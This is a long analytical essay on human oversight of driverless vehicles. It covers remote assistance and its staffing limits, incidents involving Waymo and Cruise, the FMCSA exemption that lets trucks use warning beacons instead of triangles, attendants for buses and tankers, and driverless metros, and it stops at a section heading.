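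Waymo's supervised cars come closest to the situation that laws requiring a person on board would create. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged serious enough to report, 64 happened in driverless operation and 25 with supervision. These counts do not show which was safer, because Waymo has not published how many miles the supervised cars drove. Their crash rate would be about twice the driverless rate if they drove 10 million miles, and about half if they drove 40 million.

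Even with the mileage, the comparison would be unfair to operators, because companies generally use them when the software is new or the city is unfamiliar and remove them once the system performs well. Suppose a truck's early software would cause ten crashes per million miles by itself, and operators prevent half of them, leaving five. Engineers then improve the software until it causes only one crash per million miles, and the company removes the operators. The published rates would be five crashes per million miles with an operator and one without. A reader might conclude that operators make trucks five times as dangerous, although they had halved the number of crashes.

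Differences between roads can skew the comparison in either direction. A company might assign its operators to the hardest routes, which would raise their crash rate, or to early tests on quiet roads, which would lower it. Robotaxis and trucks differ even more. A robotaxi that can't handle a situation on a 25-mile-per-hour street can often stop where it is, but a truck that stops in a highway lane creates a new hazard.

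Reporting rules also differ. Motorists leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report almost any contact until NHTSA raised the threshold in June 2025. A change in reported crashes around that date may therefore reflect the new rule. The federal database also puts all remote staff in one category, whether they steer the vehicle or only advise it. In a commentary, IIHS criticised NHTSA for not requiring complete data on crashes that involve automation.

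The most important information missing from the federal crash database is how often operators prevent crashes. Teoh and colleagues included cases where an operator took control to avoid a collision but crashed anyway. When an operator brakes in time, however, there is no crash to report. The database also cannot show how often the software would have braked on its own a moment later.

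## Can a remote worker do what a person on board would do?

A company that removes the operator from a vehicle usually employs someone elsewhere to assist it. If the vehicle has stopped in a safe place and needs guidance, the remote worker can often do about as well as someone on board. Remote workers are a much weaker substitute when a vehicle needs help within a second or two, or when a storm or power cut leaves hundreds of vehicles needing help at once.

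Much of the public information about this work comes from seven companies' replies to questions that Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent them in February 2026. The companies were Aurora (2026), which develops trucks, and May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, which work mainly on taxis and shuttles. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* summarises the replies. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles send requests for help, so the replies give more information about how the work should be done than about how it is usually done.

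### Answering a question

Waymo's reply describes remote assistance as a short exchange:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a request.
2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant with the right training.
3. The assistant reviews the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, and follows, delays or rejects it.
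5. The assistant goes back to a shared pool and waits for a request from any other car.

The exchange takes seconds on average, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If the car loses its connection, it is supposed to find a place to pull over.

Motional's cars typically stop, then send a remote assistant a proposed plan to approve or change. In 2022, about 90% of the cars' requests for help concerned unusual stationary obstacles. That share has fallen to about 6%, which the company attributes to the cars getting better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. The percentages don't show whether the cars request help less often overall.

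### Driving over a data link

Tesla was the only one of the seven to say that its staff can drive a car remotely, and it described this as a last resort. The car must be stopped before the employee takes over, and the software first checks the connection and the car's condition. The top speed is 10 mph. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

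Speed matters because a remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the car then receives the driver's commands slightly late. The table gives the one-way delays the companies reported to Markey's office and how far a car on a city street travels in that time.

| Company | One-way delay (milliseconds) | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140; worst case 500 | 1.1 to 1.6 m; worst case 5.6 m |
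| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | 1.7 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | 2.8 m |
| Nuro | 200 | 2.2 m |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | 3.4 m and 0.9 m |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 | 3.7 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | – |

Motional's staff do not drive its cars, but its figures imply that if they did so over such a link, a command would arrive 380 milliseconds after an event on the road, even if the remote driver reacted instantly. In that time, a car at 10 mph would travel 1.7 metres and a truck at 65 mph would travel 11 metres. Markey's office cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit on delay for remote assistance.

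A delay of a few tenths of a second matters much less when the car is stopped and already waiting several seconds for an answer. The remote assistant's lack of context is probably a bigger problem. The assistant joins partway through and has not seen what happened in the last minute, as an on-board operator watching the road would have. The assistant also relies largely on the vehicle's cameras and microphones, and cannot look out of the window to check them.

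### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

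The software had worked correctly until a person gave it the wrong answer. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and sometimes they can. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it. That check works when the sensors can detect the danger independently, but it is much less useful when the software needs a person to interpret a scene, because it then has little basis for checking the answer.

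An attentive operator in the car would probably have seen the bus's flashing lights and waited. But five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it, so a person at the wheel did not guarantee that a vehicle would stop.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this error. A month earlier, after previous incidents with school buses, Waymo had issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The software update did not solve the problem, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March.

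### What Cruise's remote staff saw

Unlike the car in Austin, which waited for a person, a driverless taxi run by General Motors' Cruise moved without waiting in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and dragged an injured woman along the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from two reports that Cruise had commissioned.

A Nissan with a human driver hit the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody on board. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. It had misclassified the crash as a side collision, so about a twentieth of a second after stopping it began to pull over, with the woman underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and stopped again 8.8 seconds after the impact. Cruise's remote staff, in Arizona, connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the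 impact, when the car was already moving again.

It is uncertain what the remote assistants saw. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which wrote one of the two reports, quotes notes that a Cruise employee took about ten days later. According to the notes, one assistant saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite support that, because a person could see the car pull over without realising that the woman was still under it. One of the car's cameras showed her lower legs throughout, but Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw.

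The dragging began before the staff were connected, so better video would not have prevented it. Koopman proposes that the car stay still after a collision until a person has assessed the scene. He also argues that a safety supervisor on board could have prevented the dragging, and might have slowed the car before it hit her. This seems plausible if the supervisor was paying attention, since they would have felt the impact and probably kept a foot on the brake.

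The remote staff could also have called an ambulance from Arizona, a task that didn't require such a fast reaction. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called 911. A bystander called two minutes after the crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, a remote assistant did contact 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

The industry has not clearly adopted Koopman's main lesson, though. Waymo told Markey that its cars are meant to pull over after detecting a collision, "with or without" confirmation from a remote worker. Leaving a car in a live traffic lane has its own risks, but pulling over is safe only if the software can confirm that nobody is under the car.

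### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but also to occasionally send a confirmation request to a remote assistant. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director later testified that the cars had performed well early on and that the requests overloaded the staff as the outage continued into the evening.

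The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. Waymo's whole fleet in six cities was only a little over 3,000 two months later, so the figure may count stops rather than separate cars. The agency also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

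The surge also tied up the phone line that emergency crews use to get a car moved. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The outage had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so mobile connections became less reliable just as more cars needed help. Some robotaxis were blocking others. Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, pointed out that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate problem.

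Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. There would have been no queue if each car had had an operator on board to take it through the intersection.

Waymo has mostly responded by having its cars ask remote workers fewer questions. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company had added the step of confirming with remote workers as a precaution. Removing it is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well by themselves, but that leaves less human checking on the days when intersections are most chaotic.

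### How many people does a fleet need?

The number of assistants a fleet keeps busy equals its requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. The table assumes 1,000 vehicles and 30 seconds per request.

| How often vehicles ask | Requests per hour | Assistants kept busy |
|---|---|---|
| Every two hours | 500 | About 4 |
| Every 30 minutes | 2,000 | About 17 |
| 100 ask every five minutes, the rest every two hours | 1,650 | About 14 |
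| Every five minutes | 12,000 | 100 |

Suppose the company has ten assistants on duty. On an ordinary day, when each vehicle requests help once every two hours, the standard formula for call centres gives about a 1% chance that a request has to wait.

If the power then failed and every vehicle needed an answer after each five minutes of driving, the ten assistants could not keep up. They can answer only 20 requests a minute, so reaching all 1,000 vehicles would take 50 minutes. Each vehicle would drive for five minutes and then wait for 45, leaving about 900 standing still at any time. The company could still truthfully report that its staff are idle more than half the time on average and that 99% of ordinary requests get an immediate answer.

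The call-centre formula gives reassuring results because it assumes that requests are independent, meaning that a request from one vehicle doesn't make a request from another more likely. Power cuts, snowstorms and mobile network failures all break that assumption. A company can reduce the effect of a local event on staffing by sharing staff between cities, as Waymo does, but this won't help if a faulty software update causes problems in every vehicle on the same morning. Safe staffing therefore depends on demand in the worst hour that a company is prepared to handle, which is hard to estimate from average demand.

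Waymo told Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, 70 people can answer 8,400 an hour. A thousand cars asking every five minutes would make 12,000 requests an hour, more than they could answer. If each request took ten seconds instead, about 33 people could handle the same surge. But a question about a gridlocked intersection might take longer than usual.

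Remote driving needs far more people. If each of the 1,000 vehicles needed ten minutes of remote driving every two hours, an average of about 83 remote drivers would be busy at any one time on an ordinary day. A company that relied on remote driving would lose much of the saving from taking drivers out of the vehicles.

### Would a cap on vehicles per assistant help?

The federal BUILD America 250 Act could lead to a cap on the number of vehicles per remote assistant, which would at least force companies to reveal their staffing. In March, Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of staff to vehicles. It had earlier told Senator Markey that the ratio was confidential, although the same letter gave him the number of staff and the number of vehicles.

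A sensible cap is hard to choose. In the example above, one assistant per 100 vehicles is enough on an ordinary day, but the power cut requires one per ten. A cap of ten vehicles per assistant would leave about 96 of every 100 assistants with nothing to do most of the time, while a cap of 100 would not have prevented the queue. A cap is also awkward to apply to a shared pool like Waymo's, in which no assistant is responsible for any particular car.

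A limit on waiting time would address the problem more directly. Regulators could require a company to answer requests for help within a set time, even during a simulated power cut, and to take vehicles off the road whenever it could not. Zoox says it already monitors its assistants' workload and makes fewer robotaxis available, or brings in more staff, when necessary. Taking vehicles off the road helps only if they can park without remote help and the company acts before the roads are blocked.

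### The dispute over overseas staff

Markey questioned industry officials at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed there that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half of the assistants turned out to work there. None of the other six companies uses overseas staff. A member of the House asked the Department of Transportation to investigate, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), and Markey's office announced that he was working on legislation.

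Critics of Waymo's use of overseas remote workers object to the longer delay, the risk of cyberattack and foreign legal control, and the workers' lack of American driving licences. The delay is the weakest objection, because the overseas link is only a tenth of a second slower each way, which hardly matters when an answer takes several seconds. Waymo also has a team in the United States handle collisions and other complex events.

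The objection about licences is more serious, because assistants have to interpret American road rules, including those about school buses. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines must hold a local licence, and the company says it trains them in the road rules where its cars drive. Security is difficult to judge from outside. What workers can do with the car matters as well as where they are. Tesla's staff, who are all in the United States, can drive the car remotely, while Waymo's assistants abroad cannot.

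The BUILD America 250 Act would require remote staff to be in the United States, a rule that Sidley thinks probably reflects the concerns raised at the hearing. But the bill leaves out most robotaxis, so it would not affect the Waymo staff who prompted the dispute. Aurora, the truck developer among the seven companies, already keeps all its assistants in Texas and Pennsylvania.

### What a highway truck needs

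A truck on a highway can't safely stop in its lane to wait for advice, as a taxi on a slow street often can. It has to request advice well before it reaches the problem or find somewhere safe to stop. Aurora says its trucks don't depend on a response and will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers.

A truck that needs help can pull over only where there is a shoulder or an exit. Bridges and work zones often have no usable shoulder, and a work zone is one of the most likely places for a truck to need advice. If a truck gets stuck in a lane, Aurora's remote staff cannot drive it out, because the company deliberately built its trucks without remote control of the steering, brakes or accelerator. This design also prevents careless employees and hackers from steering a loaded truck remotely. Waymo's creeping tool offers only a limited alternative. At 2 mph,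 a vehicle needs about 34 seconds to move 30 metres, and a tractor-trailer would have to move further than a car to clear the lane.

Trucks also travel through places with poor mobile coverage, far from help. Cruise's support workers reached the crash in San Francisco within 15 minutes. On an interstate between two distant towns, a crew could take hours to arrive, and it would need someone qualified to drive a tractor-trailer.

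A remote assistant also needs to know about trucks. A path that suits a taxi may be too tight for a long trailer or pass under a bridge that is too low. Aurora requires its assistants to have an ordinary driving licence, although some used to drive trucks commercially. The federal bill would generally require a commercial licence. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. If the bill's limits on working hours applied to everything an assistant does at the desk, Aurora might have to shorten its shifts, because freight drivers are limited to 11 hours of driving.

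Surges in requests for help could be worse for trucks than for taxis, even though highways usually present fewer confusing situations per mile. Driverless trucks run along a small number of routes, so one snowstorm can affect a large part of a fleet. If a storm stopped 300 trucks on the same interstate, and an assistant needed ten minutes to get each one moving again or arrange its recovery, ten assistants would need five hours for all of them.

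## What do truck drivers and bus operators do besides driving?

A truck driver inspects the truck, secures the cargo, attends hazardous loads, warns traffic after a breakdown and deals with police and fire crews. A bus operator helps people board, watches the doors and keeps order. All of this work remains when driving is automated, but little of it requires someone who can drive. The best-documented case is the warning triangle, which US regulators now let driverless trucks replace with flashing lights. They had first rejected much of the same evidence for allowing this.

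### The work left over on a truck

In October 2025, FMCSA first excused Aurora from placing warning triangles. *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) covered only warning devices and flashing lamps. Carriers still had to follow every other applicable federal safety rule, so somebody had to do the rest of a driver's work. The table suggests who could do it. An entry is a judgement if the last column cites no event or test.

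| Duty | Who or what could do it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck before a trip | Trained worker at the terminal | A proper inspection would have prevented the 2024 dump truck crash in British Columbia |
| Noticing faults on the way | Sensors for tyres, brakes and heat; checks at staffed stops | Judgement |
| Securing cargo | Loading crew; attendant or staffed stop if straps loosen | Judgement |
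| Attending a hazardous load | Trained attendant | Judgement |
| Warning traffic after a breakdown | Lights on the cab, or a person with triangles | Two studies from 2022 and about ten hours of use |
| Dealing with police and fire crews | Remote worker for information; attendant or recovery crew for physical help | Waymo's remote staff called 911 after one crash; Cruise's apparently did not after another |

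A mechanic can find a cracked wheel before departure as well as a driver can, so the inspector doesn't have to travel with the truck. Faults that develop on the road are harder to handle without a person aboard, because a sensor can detect a loose strap but can't tighten it. A carrier could limit driverless trips to sealed trailers, whose cargo needs little attention, and run them only between staffed terminals. It could keep people on trucks that carry steel or timber on open trailers.

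After a crash, a remote worker can tell the police who owns the truck and what it carries, but only if someone answers. Waymo was slow to answer during San Francisco's power cut. An attendant on board can speak to a fire crew immediately, unless the crash has injured them.

### Three triangles in ten minutes

A truck driver who stops on a highway must put out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles, within ten minutes. According to Land Line, one goes about 10 feet from the truck on the side nearest traffic, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet ahead. The driver has to move them if a nearby bend or hilltop would hide them.

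In 2023, Waymo and Aurora jointly asked FMCSA to let any company's Level 4 trucks use flashing amber beacons mounted high on the cab instead of warning triangles. To grant an exemption, FMCSA must find that it would probably be at least as safe as the existing rule. Of the public comments, 25 were in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024). Supporters included the National Fraternal Order of Police and the Institute for Safer Trucking, which worried about drivers having to walk along a highway to place triangles. Transport unions and OOIDA doubted that the beacons would be visible enough.

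### What the beacon tests found

The companies submitted two studies. In the first, which Waymo sponsored, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had 48 people drive on a closed track, half by day and half at night. They encountered a truck stopped on the shoulder, in their lane, or on the shoulder after a bend. The researchers reported that participants preferred the beacons for showing that a truck was there, but eight out of ten chose triangles as the better signal of a *stopped* truck.

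The most worrying result came from the bend in daylight, where all 12 drivers who encountered triangles detected and recognised the truck, compared with 9 of the 12 who encountered beacons. FMCSA called this "significantly worse", but the groups were too small to give much confidence in the difference. If three of the 24 drivers would have missed the truck with either device, chance alone would put all three in the beacon group 11% of the time.

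For the second study, Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles responded, without their drivers knowing about the test. The overall response rate was 2.75% higher with beacons, but it was lower in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The differences were small. Aurora tested each device for only eight minutes per combination, or 64 minutes in total. Because so many vehicles passed, the short test limits the variety of conditions more than the precision of the results. It covered a few spots on one highway, and the report did not describe the weather.

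Neither study recorded how drivers respond to a stopped truck with no warning device, so it is unclear whether drivers were responding to the beacons, the triangles or the truck itself. If most drivers would have moved over anyway, the beacons and triangles would get similar results even if neither had much effect.

Beacons are at a disadvantage on a bend because they are further from approaching traffic than warning triangles. On a 70-foot tractor-trailer, lights near the mirrors are about 60 feet ahead of the trailer's rear, while the furthest triangle is 100 feet behind it. A car at 65 mph covers that difference of about 160 feet in 1.7 seconds. Mounting the lights high should help drivers see them over a hilltop or above other cars, as the companies argued, but it won't help much if trees or a rock face hide the whole truck.

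FMCSA also pointed out that people had apparently switched on the lights in both studies, so they did not show that an automated truck would turn on its lights by itself. The agency refused the exemption in December 2024, partly because the companies wanted permission for any lights "of similar effectiveness" on any company's trucks.

### Aurora's challenge and the waivers

Aurora sued FMCSA on 10 January 2025, three months before it planned to start its driverless service in Texas (CDLLife, *Driverless trucking company takes FMCSA to court in war over warning triangles*, 2025). It told the appeals court that its data far exceeded the data FMCSA had for the warning-triangle rule (FreightWaves, *Autonomous trucking's triangle-shaped problem goes to court*).

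This is a fair criticism of the rule, but it doesn't show that the beacons work. A slightly worse substitute could lead to deaths if triangles prevent many crashes, but replacing them matters very little if they prevent hardly any. The court never had to consider the question because Aurora dropped the case after getting its first waiver.

The waiver specified several details that the original application had left open. The beacons had to be amber, sit at least 100 inches above the ground, connect to redundant power sources and flash at a different rate from the hazard lights. Trucks using them had to drive mainly on interstates, and carriers had to report any crash that happened while the beacons were on or should have been on.

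In April 2026, Aurora applied for a five-year exemption. It reported that 34 trucks had travelled more than 500,000 miles under the waiver between October and January, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). Aurora's trucks had reportedly travelled only 440,000 driverless miles up to June, so some of the trucks under the waiver probably had people on board. That hardly matters here, since approaching drivers see the same lights either way.

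The beacons flashed for a total of nearly ten hours. Aurora reported no malfunctions and no collisions involving its stopped trucks. This is some evidence that the lights turn on reliably, but very little evidence about whether they prevent crashes. At 95% confidence, ten hours without a crash rules out only rates above one crash every 3 hours and 20 minutes, which would be extremely high.

### The five-year exemption

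FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 and published its decision two days later as Federal Register document 2026-20734. The exemption applies to Aurora and to other carriers that notify the agency and meet the conditions. The beacons must come on within five minutes of a stop, and carriers must report relevant crashes within five days and submit annual reports, according to The Trucker's *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (2026).

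Aurora resubmitted the two 2022 studies with its new application, and this time FMCSA read the test evidence more favourably. Infobae's *Estados Unidos autorizó a los camiones sin conductor a prescindir de los* (2026) reports the agency's finding that motorists who saw beacons began to brake or change lanes further from the truck and, at night, passed it more slowly. This could be true even if the beacons are worse on bends, because drivers who notice a light may respond early while others miss it.

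OOIDA objected that the beacons might not work properly if a truck was lying on its side. FMCSA accepted this but said it had no data suggesting that it happens more often than triangles falling over or a driver being too badly hurt to place them. In 2024, the agency had treated gaps in the evidence as a reason to refuse the earlier application. The later application was narrower and came with more controls, which justifies some of the change, but there was still no test comparing a truck using the beacons with one that had no warning device.

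The beacons are faster to deploy than triangles. A driver may take several minutes to find the triangles and walk 100 feet back along the road, while the beacons can start flashing as soon as the truck stops. They also keep people out of traffic. An attendant placing triangles would face the same danger as a driver, so this duty is a poor reason to require either of them. FMCSA has suggested that it might eventually consider beacons for trucks with human drivers too.

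Wider use could provide much better evidence. If Aurora reaches its target of 30,000 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, and they stop as often as its trucks did under the waiver, their beacons will flash for about 90,000 hours a year. Carriers' reports would then reveal any serious problem, but only a comparison with trucks that use triangles could show which device is safer.

The litigation is ongoing. On 8 September 2026, Kostas Giannoulias, who hauls freight in a cargo van, asked the Seventh Circuit appeals court to set aside the earlier waivers. He said they exposed him to a hazard on roads in Texas and Oklahoma. FMCSA replied that the risk to him was too speculative to support a lawsuit. On 5 October, the court refused to suspend the waiver, and he asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal material that he said came from an Aurora employee. The last waiver was due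 to expire on 9 October, according to FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), so he may need to challenge the exemption separately.

### A petrol tanker still needs somebody nearby

The new exemption does not cover hazardous materials or passengers (Cruz, 2026, *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*). Aurora did not ask for either, but it did ask to use beacons on tank trucks and on trucks pulling two or three trailers, which the waivers had excluded.

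If a driverless petrol tanker broke down on a highway, the ordinary rule would still require somebody to put out warning devices within ten minutes. A remote worker can't do that, and a recovery crew would rarely arrive in time, so the carrier would need a person in the tanker or in a vehicle following it. Federal rules thus come close to requiring a person with the load, for a reason unrelated to steering. It is less clear whether an attendant could do this job, because the regulation gives it to "the driver".

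Other duties on a fuel truck call for someone nearby, such as checking for leaks, keeping smokers away, telling firefighters what is in the tank and supervising unloading. Sensors can detect vapour and a remote worker can send firefighters the cargo documents, but neither can lead a bystander away from a spill. Training in handling fuel matters more for this work than a driving licence.

The one good argument for a licence is that if a tanker develops a fault beside a row of houses and its automated driving system stops working, a driver might be able to move it somewhere safer. An attendant could only call for help and get people to leave. How much this matters depends on how often the software fails while the truck can still move safely, and on how quickly a qualified driver could get there.

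### What passengers need

Freight can usually wait in a stopped truck until somebody comes, but bus passengers may fall ill, fight, or need to get out. The table gives a rough judgement of who could do each of a bus operator's duties besides driving.

| Duty | Needs someone who can drive? | Attendant | Remote worker | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding and securing a wheelchair | No | Helps with the ramp and straps | Can give instructions | Automatic ramp; restraint the passenger can use alone |
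| Watching the doors | No | Checks that nobody is caught | Can check cameras | Door sensors that stop the bus from leaving |
| Preventing falls | Only for smoother braking | Helps people sit before the bus moves | Can make announcements | Gentler braking; handrails; seat belts |
| Dealing with disorder | No | Can calm people or get help | Can speak to passengers and call police | Alarm and cameras |
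| Evacuation | No | Opens exits and helps people out | Can open doors if the connection works | Emergency door releases |
| Children crossing | No | Checks the road and counts children | Limited by camera views | Sensors, stop arms and an interlock |

Equipment can replace some of this work, but passengers differ in what they can do for themselves. A wheelchair user may be able to board alone but need someone to fasten a strap, and to release it if the bus fills with smoke. One attendant might not be enough for several such passengers, but having a commercial driving licence would not help the attendant release them faster.

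Falls are an unusual case because the driving itself can cause them. Suppose a standing passenger's centre of gravity is 1 metre above the floor and their feet are 40 centimetres apart in the direction of travel. Without a handrail or a quick step, they begin to topple when the bus slows by more than about 2 m/s². Hard braking can easily be more than twice that. From 20 mph, a bus that brakes gently enough to keep them upright needs about 20 metres to stop, compared with 8 metres at 5 m/s².

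Hard braking can injure bus passengers even if the bus hits nothing, so software can prevent falls by detecting hazards early or cause them by braking hard for a shadow. An attendant can't catch everyone in a sudden stop, but can ask people to sit down or hold on before the bus leaves. Companies' crash reports may miss these injuries because the federal definition of a crash that FMCSA adopted in its 2025 waiver requires an impact with another road user or with property. A passenger's fall during braking would not count by itself.

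At a school bus stop, the main danger often comes from other vehicles. No driver or attendant on the school bus in Austin could have made the Waymo car and the other vehicles stop, but a person by the door might have kept a child from stepping out.

### A driver can't watch the road and the passengers

On an ordinary bus, the driver does all of these jobs while driving. Automating the driving could give passengers more help, because a staff member on board could walk through the bus, settle an argument or sit with someone who feels ill.

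A law that requires an on-board operator would prevent much of this help if the operator has to monitor the road whenever the bus is moving. An operator cannot stop a fight on the bus and watch for cars braking ahead at the same time.

One person can look after the road and the passengers more easily in turn than at the same time. On a school bus, the same person could help children across the road while the bus is stationary, then return to the driver's seat. If legislators want constant supervision of both, they need to require two people or accept that one job will sometimes go undone.

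### Which trips need an attendant, and which need a driver?

Requiring an attendant is a different policy from requiring a driver. An attendant can move around and needs training specific to the passengers or cargo, while a driver needs a licence, regular practice, working controls within reach and enough spare attention to use them. The federal BUILD America 250 Act applies one "operator" requirement to vehicles carrying children and those carrying placarded loads, although the reasons for having someone on board differ.

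The strongest reason to keep an adult on a bus carrying children is to care for them. Young children may not know how to leave a smoking bus or where to stand after it breaks down on a highway, so they need an adult even if the software never makes a driving error. Having children aboard does not give an operator more time to prevent a crash. A law based on children's needs should therefore require an attendant on every trip, and a driver as well only if there is evidence that drivers catch the software's mistakes.

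Hazardous goods also mostly need an attendant, though with different skills. The case for a driver is somewhat stronger here than on a school bus, because moving a stranded tanker away from homes could prevent a disaster. A legislature could require a trained attendant on board and a licensed driver who can reach the truck within a set time. On remote roads, the carrier might find it cheaper to employ one person who can do both jobs.

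Oversized loads depend more on driving skill. A crew moving a bridge section may have to steer it around a tight corner with little room on either side, slowly enough that a person has time to judge the gap and stop. This supports Alabama's proposal to require a human driver for loads that need a special permit. The need is greatest on local roads and at junctions, because on a straight, empty interstate the driver would mostly be watching the software steer.

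## What have driverless trains shown about removing the driver?

Driverless metros have carried passengers for more than 40 years, far longer than driverless taxis or trucks. They show that removing the driver can work routinely when a vehicle has a closed track to itself and can stop without being hit, but a highway meets neither condition. Evidence from trains with staff on board applies more easily to roads. In Washington, an operator supervising an automated train could not prevent a fatal collision, and the long American dispute over crew sizes has produced very little data on whether a second crew member makes a train safer.

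### Who does what at each grade

The railway scale has four grades of automation (GoA), which differ mainly in the work left to staff on the train.

| Grade | What the train does by itself | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | May brake if it goes too fast or passes a red signal | Driver starts, drives and stops the train and operates the doors |
| GoA2 | Drives between stations and stops at the platform | Driver stays in the cab, usually handles doors and departure, and takes over if necessary |
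| GoA3 | Also starts by itself and needs nobody in the cab | Attendant on board handles doors and emergencies |
| GoA4 | Runs the whole service, including the doors | Control room staff supervise; crews go out to trains that need help |

A GoA2 driver has much the same job as an on-board operator in an automated truck, and a GoA3 attendant has no driving duty in normal service. But the railway scale partly describes staffing, while SAE's levels describe only what a vehicle can do.

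GoA4 lines are still a small part of the world's metros. UITP, the international public transport association, counted 64 such lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, totalling 1,026 km (*World Report on Metro Automation*, 2020). It expected that length to triple by 2023 if projects stayed on schedule. The actual length in 2023 was 1,686 km, about 9% of all metro track, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. The new forecast of more than 3,400 km by 2030 may also be optimistic. Riyadh has the longest driverless network, at 176 km, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros*.

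No public study seems to compare injury rates on GoA4 lines with those on similar lines that have drivers. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret because driverless lines tend to be newer and to have better signalling and stations. A low injury rate might be due more to platform doors than to the absence of a driver. The best available figures come from Washington, where the same trains have run on the same tracks under manual and automatic control, but a driver was aboard in both cases, so the figures don't show the effect of removing one.

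### Why a metro is easier to automate than a road

Metros have always relied mainly on signalling to prevent collisions, even when someone is driving. A train at 55 mph that slows by 1 metre per second every second, a typical rate, needs about 300 metres to stop, and in a curved tunnel the driver may see much less track than that. Automation therefore takes over less of the driver's safety work on a metro than it would on a road.

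| Protection | Driverless metro | Highway | Bus route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate track | Keeps out other traffic and most people | Trucks share lanes with human drivers and pass road workers | Buses share streets with cars, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Central signalling | Tracks every train and controls the distance between them | Nothing tracks or controls every vehicle | Traffic lights control junctions, but not the gaps between vehicles |
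| Platform doors, where fitted | Stop people from falling onto the track | No equivalent beside a breakdown or work zone | Passengers wait at an open kerb |
| Stopping as a safe response | Signalling holds back the trains behind | Traffic can hit a stopped truck | Safer at low speeds, but the bus may block the street |

The separate track matters most to running trains without a driver. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) counts only railways with an exclusive right-of-way as metros. On such a railway, the software does not have to predict whether a car will pull out or a cyclist will swerve, and it can treat almost anything on the track as a reason to stop.

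Stopping is not always safe, even on a metro. If a tunnel fills with smoke, passengers need to leave the train, and someone may have to lead them out. Cities that convert old lines to GoA4 have to plan for this. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* lists emergency management, staffing, platform doors and upgrades to old infrastructure among the main parts of such projects. Cities adapt the railway to driverless trains, while truck developers mostly try to build vehicles that can cope with existing roads.

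### The collision at Fort Totten

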